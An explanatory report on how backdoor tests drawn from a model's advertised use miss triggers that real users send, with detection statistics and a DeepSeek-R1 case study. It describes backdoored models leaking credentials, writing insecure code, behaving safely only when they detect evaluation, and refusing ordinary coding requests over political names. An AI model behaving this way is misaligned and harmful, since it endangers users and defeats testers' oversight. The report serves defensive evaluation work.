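# Why backdoor tests drawn from a model's advertised use miss triggers that real users send

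## What a backdoor test samples, and what it leaves out

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a topic, a date, a language or a situation. The payload is what the model then does, such as giving a wrong answer or writing unsafe code.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question ("I think the answer is Quito"), so the model is trained to give the right answer, Lima for Peru, whatever the user guessed. A fraction of the training examples are then poisoned by putting the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the answer to agree with the guess. The finished model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it did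 before, but when the phrase comes first, it agrees with nearly every wrong guess. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload. The firing rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, here close to 100%. Nothing in the ordinary answers points to the phrase, so a tester who can only ask questions has to guess it.

Backdoored models rarely produce their payload in ordinary use. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never produced the payload, and none of the others produced it more than five times. The payload appeared on just 20 prompts, most of which asked the model to transform a given input, for instance to decode a cipher.

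Backdoors in neural networks predate chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces them to 2013 work by Geigel, who embedded a payload, activated by a specific trigger sequence, in a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A guide to attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) names BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor attack to work by poisoning training data. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

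Triggers have since become less conspicuous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a backdoored system as a benign policy, a malicious policy and a function T that selects between them. The system follows the malicious policy when T = 1 and the benign one when T = 0. T depends on everything available to the system, including the conversation, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory and configuration. The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase, but two or three technical terms that occur together can also activate the malicious policy, and some triggers depend on the software around the model as much as on the prompt. There are too many possible combinations to test exhaustively.

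*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors that an attacker sets off from those that ordinary users set off unknowingly because the trigger is a common word, such as a politician's name. The distinction matters a good deal to testers because no customer will type "Quartz ledger:" by chance, but politicians' names appear in customers' requests every day. When the trigger is a common word, the choice of test inputs can determine whether anyone finds the backdoor before customers do.

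### How a backdoor gets into a model

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Developers scrape more text from the web than anyone can read, and NIST points out that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the domains can replace the page with their own text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluation protocols can fail to detect this kind of backdoor.

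A publisher can also build a backdoor into a model and give the model away. Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained, and NIST notes that a backdoor in such a model can survive the company's own fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and even additional safety training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent (a model that operates software tools) with openly available weights, which a company might download. The agent's makers fine-tuned it on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. The agent carries out its task whatever the date, but also sends off the credentials when the date falls in 2026.

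A model can learn a trigger that nobody meant to plant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model looked fine on general questions. It gave no misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They had poisoned the recipes on purpose, but the model generalised from the fish dishes to conversations about fishing trips, which were not in its training data.

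Commercial models have milder versions of the same fault. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" The model replied that this was incorrect, and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in the training data, which link a habit like contradicting the user to the surface form of a question. They write that providers typically discover the full range of these failures only after release, once a wide variety of users have run into them.

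NIST's glossary limits the term *backdoor poisoning attack* to behaviour that an adversary selected, so the fishing-trip model does not strictly qualify. This restriction is of little use to a tester, because an accidental backdoor is hidden in the same way, and there is no attacker whose motives might help the tester guess the trigger.

### A test is a sample of inputs

Suppose a company sells a model as a Python coding assistant. The model has a backdoor that makes it write code with a security hole when a request mentions a certain region of the world.

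Before the release, a tester reads the product page and writes test inputs to match, such as requests to sort a list, read a file, or find out why a function fails. Each input is a probe, sent to the model to examine its response. A grader, either a person or another model, checks each response for security holes and other misbehaviour. This is a black-box test because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs, not the weights or internal activity. The grader finds nothing wrong, so the test result is clean. But no probe mentions the region, because nothing on the product page gave the tester a reason to.

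Then one customer asks the model for a booking form for a clinic in the region. Another has an office there, and the code editor sends the project's settings, including the address, with every question. Both get code with a security flaw. This example is invented, but CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports something similar in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose code became less secure when its instructions named certain regions or groups. This effect was probably unintended.

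The tester drew inputs from the claimed domain, the range of uses that the developer advertises for the model. The customers produced the query stream, the inputs that users actually send to the deployed model, including context such as attached files, the date, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation). Context is included because it can contain the trigger even when the user types nothing unusual. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents run with a system prompt that records the user's name, location and network address, and one backdoor's trigger is the location "Reykjavik".

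Trigger mass is the share of inputs from a given source that contain the trigger. It is ε for the tester's probes and δ for the query stream. For the coding assistant, ε is zero because none of the probes mention the region, and δ is the share of real requests that do. The mismatch is the difference between ε and δ.

Tests based on a model's advertised use can miss triggers even in the kind of work the company advertises. For example, the company advertises Python coding, and the request for a booking form in Python still contains the trigger. Real requests include places, names, employers and half-finished files, while prompts written from a product description's list of tasks tend to contain little beyond the task.

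NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions, and an evaluator can calculate how much more uncertain it is. But the calculation covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the procedure that produced the questions about lists and files would never have produced one about the region, the margin of error doesn't account for questions about the region.

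### Why testers start from the claimed domain

It still makes sense to start testing with the model's claimed domain. The developer has already written that domain down, so nobody has to collect private conversations to find out what it is, and prompts for it are easy to write. It is also what the buyer asked about, since someone who pays for a Python assistant first wants to know whether it writes good Python.

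NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes a programme that tests AI applications at three levels, the first of which is "model testing to confirm claimed capabilities". NIST's report on the pilot (2025) prints the prompts for that level, and they give an idea of how much such testing leaves out. There are three for an application that discusses television series without spoilers, five for a travel planner and eight for a meal planner, all eight about the same July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs. Someone who had read one line about each application could have written all sixteen. NIST was not looking for backdoors, and it also tested the applications in other ways. Some people tried to break the applications' rules, and others used them in realistic settings, with a "Free Play" session before each task that invited inputs on any topic, including ones outside the claimed domain.

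Regulation also favors testing a model's intended purpose. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the 2024 text that AI Act Explorer publishes, requires tests to ensure that high-risk AI systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", against thresholds that suit that purpose. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and they may test in real-world conditions. But the intended purpose is the only thing every such test has to cover, and a provider with a limited budget will test it first.

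### Four reasons for a clean result on a backdoored model

A mismatch between advertised and actual use is only one reason a test may miss a backdoor, and each reason calls for a different remedy. The trigger may also fall within the advertised use but be rare, the model may detect that it is being tested, or the grader may overlook the payload.

In a mismatch, the source of the probes never or hardly ever produces the trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) states that a compromised text classifier can appear fully functional if the trigger never appears in the validation set. For the coding assistant, ten times as many prompts from the same product page would not have changed the result.

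A short test can also miss a trigger inside the claimed domain. For example, a backdoor might respond to an obscure Python library that the product page lists as supported, and the test might not include a probe about that library. More probes do help in this case, because the chance of detection grows with their number, as well as with ε and the firing rate. A low firing rate makes a backdoor harder to detect in much the same way as a rare trigger does. A tester who asked the model of Dubiński and colleagues only once about a fishing trip would most likely have received a harmless answer.

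A probe can also contain the region's name and still get clean code, because the backdoor depends on signs that distinguish real use from a test. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation and to switch to harmful behaviour on a cue from the deployment context, such as the current year in the system prompt. The coding assistant might write its security hole only when the region's name appears among a real project's files. This could also be called a mismatch, with the whole situation as the trigger, so the line between the two cases is blurred. The practical difference is that the tester has already found the right topic and now has to make the probe look like real use.

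Finally, the payload can appear in a response and the grader can fail to recognize it. CrowdStrike used a language model to grade its code samples and compared the grades with a human's on 85 of them. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, but if only one response in a test contains the payload, the test will miss it if the grader misjudges that response.

After a backdoor is discovered, the tester can often tell from the old records which of these things happened, starting by searching the probes for the trigger. If a probe contains the trigger and the response contains the payload, the grader missed it. A harmless response to such a probe suggests that the backdoor has a low firing rate or that the probe did not look like real use. If no probe contains the trigger, the tester needs to check whether the instructions for writing probes could ever have produced one that did.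 Given enough probes, they could have produced one with the obscure library, but never one with the region.

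## How the source of the probes changes the chance of detection

A probe exposes a backdoor only if it contains the trigger (probability ε), the payload then appears (probability s, the firing rate) and the grader recognizes it (probability g, the grader's sensitivity). One probe therefore exposes the backdoor with probability εsg. If the tester draws m probes independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − εsg)^m, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

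1 − (1 − εsg)^m

For probes from the query stream, δ replaces ε. The firing rate could also differ between the two sources, but the calculations below keep s and g fixed so that only the source changes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula for the chance that a deployed model fails at least once. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour, this chance is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ is the product over all queries. For a backdoored model, pᵢ is close to zero for nearly every query and equals s for the few that contain the trigger.

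Veterinarians do a similar calculation when they test a sample of cattle to show that a country is free of an infection. They first choose a "design prevalence", the minimum level they assume the infection would reach if it were present, and then calculate the probability that the sample would produce no positive tests at that level (reviewed in Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). Someone testing a model must likewise assume a value for ε or δ, because nobody can measure how common an unknown trigger is.

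### Ten thousand probes from different sources

In the coding assistant example, suppose the region's name appears in one of every 2,000 real requests but in only one of every million prompts written from the product page, perhaps because a prompt about sorting happens to include a list of places. Suppose also that the firing rate is 0.7 and the grader recognizes 90% of payloads. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the chance of detection depends on the source of the probes.

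| Source of the probes | Share with the trigger | Chance of detection with 10,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed domain | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 4.8 million |
| One-tenth real queries, the rest from the claimed domain | about 1 in 20,000 | 27% | 93,000 |
| Query stream | 1 in 2,000 | 96% | 9,500 |

The last column gives the m at which the detection formula equals 0.95, which is roughly 3/(εsg). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same rule for a trigger that always fires and a grader that never misses. In that case, a tester who accepts a probability η of failure needs about ln(1/η)/ε probes. At ε = 0.001, that is 2,996 probes for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

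A better grader would barely help the tester who works from the product page. Even if the grader caught every payload and the trigger always set off the backdoor, 10,000 probes drawn from that page would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Those two improvements together would make each probe 1.6 times as likely to detect the backdoor, while switching to real queries would make it 500 times as likely.

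In the mixed test, the 1,000 real queries alone would give a 27.0% chance of finding the backdoor. The other 9,000 probes raise that chance by less than half a percentage point.

Tests that use real queries can also miss the backdoor. If the region appeared in only one request in 100,000, testing 10,000 real queries would find the backdoor about 6% of the time, yet an assistant that answers a million requests a day would still give customers about seven insecure programs daily. At one request in 2,000, it would give them 350 a day. Jones and colleagues note more generally that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

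The formula also does not account for false alarms. According to Meletis and colleagues, veterinarians usually assume that there are none, because someone will investigate every positive result until it is confirmed or refuted. The tester would have to investigate every flagged response in the same way. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 10,000 real queries produce about 100 false alarms and about three genuine detections, and the tester has to separate them to find the backdoor.

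### Probes that are not independent

The detection formula assumes that each probe is drawn independently. Sending the same probe a hundred times gives the payload more chances to appear only if that probe contains the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, used repetition as the baseline for another method. They planted backdoors in six open-weight models and sent each model twenty ordinary prompts, repeating each one. Repetition exposed a backdoor in one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

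Repeating probes can lower the chance of detection even when they come from the query stream. A tester limited to 10,000 calls to the model could send 5,000 real queries twice each, which improves the odds that a query containing the trigger will expose a payload that fires only 70% of the time. But the overall chance of detection falls from 96% to 88% because the test covers half as many queries. Repeating probes makes sense when real queries are harder to get than calls to the model.

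Real queries also cluster by customer. The office in the region includes its address in every request, so its trigger mass is close to 1, while most customers never mention the place. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly on dry roads but someone drives every day in a snowy region.

Suppose that one customer in 2,000 is like that office, that nobody else triggers the backdoor, and that all customers send the same number of requests. The trigger mass of the stream is still one in 2,000. If the tester takes one request from each of 10,000 customers, the chance of detection is 96%, as before. If the tester takes 100 requests from each of 100 customers, the chance of detection falls to about 5%, the chance that those 100 customers include one from the region.

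Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the sample size a study needs. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives it as D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations from each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. His example is a survey of whether households still use donated cooking stoves. With 75 households per village and ρ = 0.20, D is 15.8, so the survey needs almost sixteen times as many households as a simple random sample would. For the tester with 100 customers, b is 100 and ρ is 1, so D is 100 and the 10,000 queries give only as much information as 100 independent ones.

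### When the source never produces the trigger

If ε is one in a million, a tester could still probably find the backdoor by generating 4.8 million prompts. If ε is zero, the chance of detection is 1 − 1^m, which is zero however many prompts (m) the tester generates.

The tester cannot use the results to tell these two situations apart, because 10,000 clean responses look the same in both. Comparing the probes with a sample of real queries does not reliably distinguish them either. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that existing statistical tests can detect when two sets of data come from different distributions. Those tests are poor at showing whether one source lacks a kind of input altogether or only produces it less often.

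Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to elicit a bad response, even if it hasn't done so yet, and extrapolate from the ten highest values to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast misuse risks for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assume that the test queries and the deployed queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that beta-test data can partly close a gap between the two, though not if users' requests change later.

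Even when the test queries come from the right distribution, this method may miss a well-hidden backdoor. It uses the most dangerous test queries to estimate how much worse later ones will be, but those queries may show no sign of the backdoor. For example, the probability of the payload can be practically zero for a request about a clinic in one country and 0.7 for the same request about a clinic in another.

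### Why reweighting the results does not fix the sample

Statisticians often have data from one distribution but want to know about another. They usually handle this with importance sampling, which weights each observation by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. An observation that is twice as likely under the distribution that produced it as under the target should therefore get a weight of one half (Hesterberg, 1995, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*).

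This could be applied to the coding assistant by counting each triggered probe δ/ε = 500 times, because triggered requests are 500 times as common in the query stream as among the probes. The reweighted estimates are correct on average. Their mean is 500 × εsg, which equals δsg, the 0.03% rate at which the grader finds payloads in real use.

The average of these estimates is correct, but no individual test gives an estimate near the true rate. In 99.4% of tests with 10,000 product-page probes, no probe reveals the payload, so the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others, exactly one probe does. It counts as 500, so the estimate is 500 in 10,000, or 5%, which is about 160 times too high.

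*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language model outputs, calls this problem *under-coverage*. If the sampling distribution gives too little probability to some of the ways the rare event can happen, the weights become extremely large and the estimate can collapse.

When ε is zero, the weight δ/ε is undefined, and there is no triggered probe to apply it to. Owen (2018), in the lecture *Monte Carlo*, states that reweighting requires a sampling distribution that gives positive probability to every input that contributes to the quantity of interest. Product-page probes violate this condition when they give triggered inputs zero probability.

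For classifier training, Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss is strictly lower than the true loss, whatever the classifier, if the deployed data include inputs that the training source cannot produce. The proof assumes that every input carries at least some loss. The difference is the loss on the missing inputs. If only payloads count as loss for the coding assistant, all the loss comes from the missing inputs, and the tester's reweighted estimate is zero.

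The tester also does not know the weights in practice, because calculating δ/ε requires knowing the trigger. Without it, the tester would have to estimate the ratio between two distributions over whole prompts. *Mandoline* (2021), which uses reweighting to evaluate models on new data, describes how hard this is for complex, high-dimensional data. Testers can also use importance sampling to search for rare inputs instead of reweighting old ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest behaviours such a search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is again zero.

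Reweighting works once the sample includes some real queries. Hesterberg recommends a "defensive mixture", in which a share λ of the sample comes from the target distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. He generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The mixed test of the coding assistant, with one-tenth real queries, is a defensive mixture with λ = 0.1. A probe that reveals the payload now has a weight of about 10 instead of 500, and one such probe in 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.1%, which is still three times too high but usable.

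In one demonstration by Fang and colleagues, the training data covered two squares of a grid and the deployed data covered four. Ordinary reweighting failed completely in one arrangement of the squares, even though the researchers had one labelled example from each square. Their own method succeeded because it applied reweighting only to the squares that the training data covered and added the examples from the other squares directly. A tester could likewise use product-page prompts to stand in for the real requests that resemble them, and real queries for everything else.

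Estimating how often a payload appears takes far more data than finding it once. Owen's rule of thumb is that estimating an event's probability with a typical error of 10% requires a sample of about 100 divided by that probability. For the coding assistant, this is about 317,000 real queries, compared with 9,500 for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. If the probes come only from the product page, the estimate requires 159 million.

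### A limit on what any analysis of the responses can achieve

Perhaps a cleverer statistical method could get more out of the same responses. Srivastava proves a limit for passive testers, meaning those who draw probes from a fixed source and do not adapt them to earlier responses. (Separate results cover testers who adapt and triggers that rely on cryptography.) Whatever method a passive tester uses to estimate the model's risk in deployment, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

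(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Here L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. Loss is a score from 0 for a harmless response to 1 for the worst. The proof compares two models that the tester can hardly tell apart.

1. The two models respond identically to every input without the trigger. One of them is also safe on inputs with the trigger, and the other is not, so their risks in deployment differ by δL.
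2. A single probe lacks the trigger with probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, the tester learns nothing about which model is responding.
3. All m probes lack the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. In that event the complete records of the two tests look the same.
4. Suppose that a coin toss decides which model the tester gets. Even the best rule for telling them apart then picks the wrong model with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying the two gives the bound. Since it holds for the average of the two models, it holds for at least one of them.

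For the coding assistant, suppose a response has a loss of 1 if it contains the payload and 0 otherwise. With a firing rate of 0.7, L is 0.7 and the true risk is δL, or 350 payloads per million requests. After 10,000 product-page probes, the factor (1 − ε)^m is still 0.99, so the bound is about 87 per million, a quarter of the true risk. Halving the bound would take 693,000 probes, and if ε were zero, no number of probes would reduce it. If the probes came from the query stream, the factor would be (1 − δ)^m, which is less than 0.01 after 10,000 probes, and the bound would drop below one per million.

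The constant in the bound is smaller than it could be. If the two tests produce identical records, the tester must report the same number for both models. The errors for the two models then add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2, twice what the formula gives.

This is a worst-case result, and Srivastava acknowledges that it does not imply that typical models have hidden triggers. It only concerns what a tester can learn if a model has one. A tester might have good reason to consider the unsafe model unlikely, but that reason would have to come from other evidence, such as a trustworthy record of the training data, and not from the probes.

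### Payloads that only raise the rate of ordinary faults

A single payload can be enough to reveal a backdoor if it is a line of code that sends passwords to a stranger, but many payloads are less conspicuous. CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code when the instructions contained no trigger words. The rate was 27.2% when the instructions said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

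The detection formula is no use here. Ten thousand requests to a model with a 19% fault rate produce about 1,900 pieces of vulnerable code whether or not the model has a backdoor. The tester cannot tell which faults the trigger caused and which would have occurred anyway, so they have to compare fault rates.

Stevenson gives a formula for the number of observations needed in each of two equal groups to tell one proportion from another. In its simplest form it is

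n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that a study of this size would detect a real difference of this magnitude four times out of five. For 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410.

That is a modest number for someone who already suspects the trigger and can write it into every prompt, but CrowdStrike's experiment collected fewer responses in each context. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran 50 coding tasks five times in each of 121 contexts, which makes 250 responses per context. If those responses were independent, comparing two contexts would detect a difference of this size about 59% of the time.

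A tester who does not know the trigger has to wait for it to appear in real queries. If it appears in one query in 2,000, collecting 410 triggered responses takes about 820,000 queries. A test with 10,000 queries would contain about five triggered ones, and the tester would expect one fault among them at the ordinary rate and 1.4 at the raised rate. Because untriggered queries are plentiful, the tester can use all of them as the comparison group, which lowers the requirement to about 230 triggered responses, or roughly 460,000 queries in total.

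All of this assumes that the tester puts the triggered requests into a group of their own. Without any grouping, the backdoor raises the overall fault rate from 19% to 19.004%, and detecting that would take more than a billion responses from the model and as many again from a clean one. Grouping requests too broadly also makes the backdoor harder to detect. Suppose the tester compares requests that mention anywhere on the continent with requests that do not, and only a tenth of the first group mention the region itself. The difference between the groups shrinks from 8.2 percentage points to 0.8, so the tester needs about 36,500 responses in each group. Collecting them would take 7.3 million real queries, even though the broader group fills up ten times as fast.

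The tester could instead try many groupings, one for each place name, employer or software library that appears in the requests. But with a thousand groupings and a 5% threshold, about fifty will look suspicious by chance. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here raises the number of triggered responses needed from 410 to about 1,250. If one real query in 2,000 contains the trigger, that takes 2.5 million queries. A test of 10,000 real queries would therefore very probably reveal a trigger that causes password theft, but has almost no chance of revealing that the same trigger makes the code somewhat worse.

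## Which triggers lie outside the advertised use

A product page lists the tasks a model is good at. It gives a tester little idea of which people and places users will mention, what language they will write in, what text their software will add, or what state they will be in. Any of these can be a trigger, and some users routinely send each one.

Topics and names are easy to overlook as triggers because they can come up in almost any task. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers when they asked it how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry" to the question. People who work in ports or on boats would send that trigger without noticing, but a tester with a list of general questions about money would have no reason to include it.

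Language alone can be a trigger. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give biased answers to questions in one language, such as German, and normal answers to questions in any other. Across 15 languages, poisoning 5% of the training data was in most cases enough to make the backdoor fire more than 90% of the time. A tester who writes only in English never sends the German trigger, even though German speakers send it in nearly every message. This gap is easier to close than most because the tester can translate existing probes.

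Some triggers are in text that the user never sees. One example is the agent that leaks credentials when the system date falls in 2026. An operator's system prompt can also contain a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code (20%) and harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the system prompt included instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. A company that uses such a template sends the trigger with every request, so its trigger mass is 1, but the trigger mass is 0 in a test with an empty system prompt.

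The user's situation can also change what a model does. Murray and colleagues found that when a parent had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 could call the parent's message "an amusing little riddle". Gemini 3 gave a clinical analysis to a person with severe cancer, a young son and heavy debts, and concluded that some of the principles the person had listed counted against treatment. Testers who work from a product page tend to write calm messages rather than the kind people send when they are in trouble.

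In the extreme case, the trigger is one person's natural voice. *You Are the Trigger* describes speech models with this kind of backdoor. In a backdoored version of OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, the payload appeared for 90% of new recordings of the target speaker and about 2% of recordings of other people. The target sends the trigger just by talking, and a written transcript of the conversation does not contain it.

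### Triggers that only an attacker knows

The people in these examples all set off the backdoor unknowingly, but other triggers are secret. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless one in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which the developers of the Gaperon language models had planted for research. The trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that no customer would type by accident, and the payload is a switch from English to French or German.

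For a phrase like that, δ is practically zero in ordinary traffic, so 10,000 real queries are hardly more likely to contain it than 10,000 prompts written from the product page. The phrase also does customers no harm until the attacker uses it, perhaps by typing it into a company's chatbot or hiding it in a web page that the model will read. We can't tell from past queries how often that will happen.

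Whether a trigger stays secret depends on the model's customers as well as the phrase. A rare Latin phrase is more likely to stay secret in a coding assistant than in a homework helper for Latin students, who might type it by chance.

### Security flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code

CrowdStrike, a US security company, studied triggers that users would send unknowingly, in a model that anyone can download. Its 50 coding tasks covered ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike added phrases that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times in each of 121 settings, so each model received 30,250 prompts.

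The grader scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 itself instead of using DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not have affected the results.

CrowdStrike found that the share of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example from its report, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure PHP code for a financial task. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. Its output still included the claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

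In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a web application and included several of the triggers in the request, among them a reference to Uyghurs. The application had a sign-up page and an administrators' panel, but the model had not written code to check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but they were much milder.

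DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, whereas Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line apology.

The refusals are much easier to detect than the insecure code. Five requests that mention Falun Gong would produce at least one refusal 95% of the time, and no grader would overlook it. A tester needs hundreds of responses that contain a name to establish that the name makes the code somewhat worse, as the sample-size calculation showed. But a tester who knows only that DeepSeek-R1 writes good code would not run either test.

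### How much the figures show

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare, 2025), Uren called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected CrowdStrike of picking the worst cases. The 27.2% figure is for one very specific scenario. Uren asked what the results were for Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Tibet without the industrial control system, and assumed they were not as bad.

The Washington Post published figures in September 2025 that partly answer the question, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them. They appear to come from the same experiment that CrowdStrike reported two months later.

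| Purpose of the code | Share of responses with flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Slashdot |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Slashdot |

The settings that produced 19% and 27.2% differ in two ways, since theLATTER mentions both industrial control systems and Tibet. Mentioning industrial control systems alone accounts for 3.8 points of the increase, which leaves 4.4 points for adding Tibet. Each setting had 250 responses, and if those were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 4.4 points or more about a quarter of the time.

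The figure for Islamic State is harder to explain by chance. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries*, DeepSeek refused 61% of requests that mentioned the group, so perhaps only 98 of the 250 responses contained any code. Even with so few, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. But the gap is weak evidence about Chinese politics, because a model from any country might respond oddly to a request from a terrorist group.

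CrowdStrike reports that several modifiers made a statistically significant difference, and mentions Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. With about 120 settings compared with the baseline, roughly six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The fact that all three names are sensitive in China is also weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the eight political phrases CrowdStrike tried are sensitive there.

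Another difficulty is that CrowdStrike assumes irrelevant phrases would not affect an unbiased model. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical constituent at a time from prompts for security-relevant code. Which constituent was removed, and where it had been in the prompt, significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. Some of the change CrowdStrike measured could therefore come from adding any phrase. A fairer baseline for "based in Tibet" would be "based in the USA", which is also on CrowdStrike's list.

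The refusals are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treats some of these names differently, and CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's responses often had even stronger biases. It is far less certain how much worse the code gets.

### Whether an accidental association counts as a backdoor

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad qualities. This association could then have affected everything the model wrote when those names appeared, including code. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to be sure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more alarmed and presented the findings as a sign of the combined threat of adversarial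 influence and cyber espionage (FDD, 2025).

The flaws fit CrowdStrike's explanation better. A spy would want code that works and has a hole the spy knows about. Invalid PHP would be useless to a spy, and the first user to open the administrators' panel without a password would notice the problem.

An unintended association can still be a backdoor under this report's definition, which does not depend on intent. Dubiński and colleagues also write that their accidental cases resemble backdoors. DeepSeek-R1's refusals fit the definition well. Its insecure code is a borderline case because the model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time even without the trigger, so the trigger only makes an existing fault more common.

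Where a tester should look depends partly on whether someone planted the trigger deliberately. Accidental triggers come from the training data, so anyone who knows how a developer trained a model can make informed guesses about them. CrowdStrike admits that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model. Most buyers know much less about the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester could guess the triggers without that knowledge.

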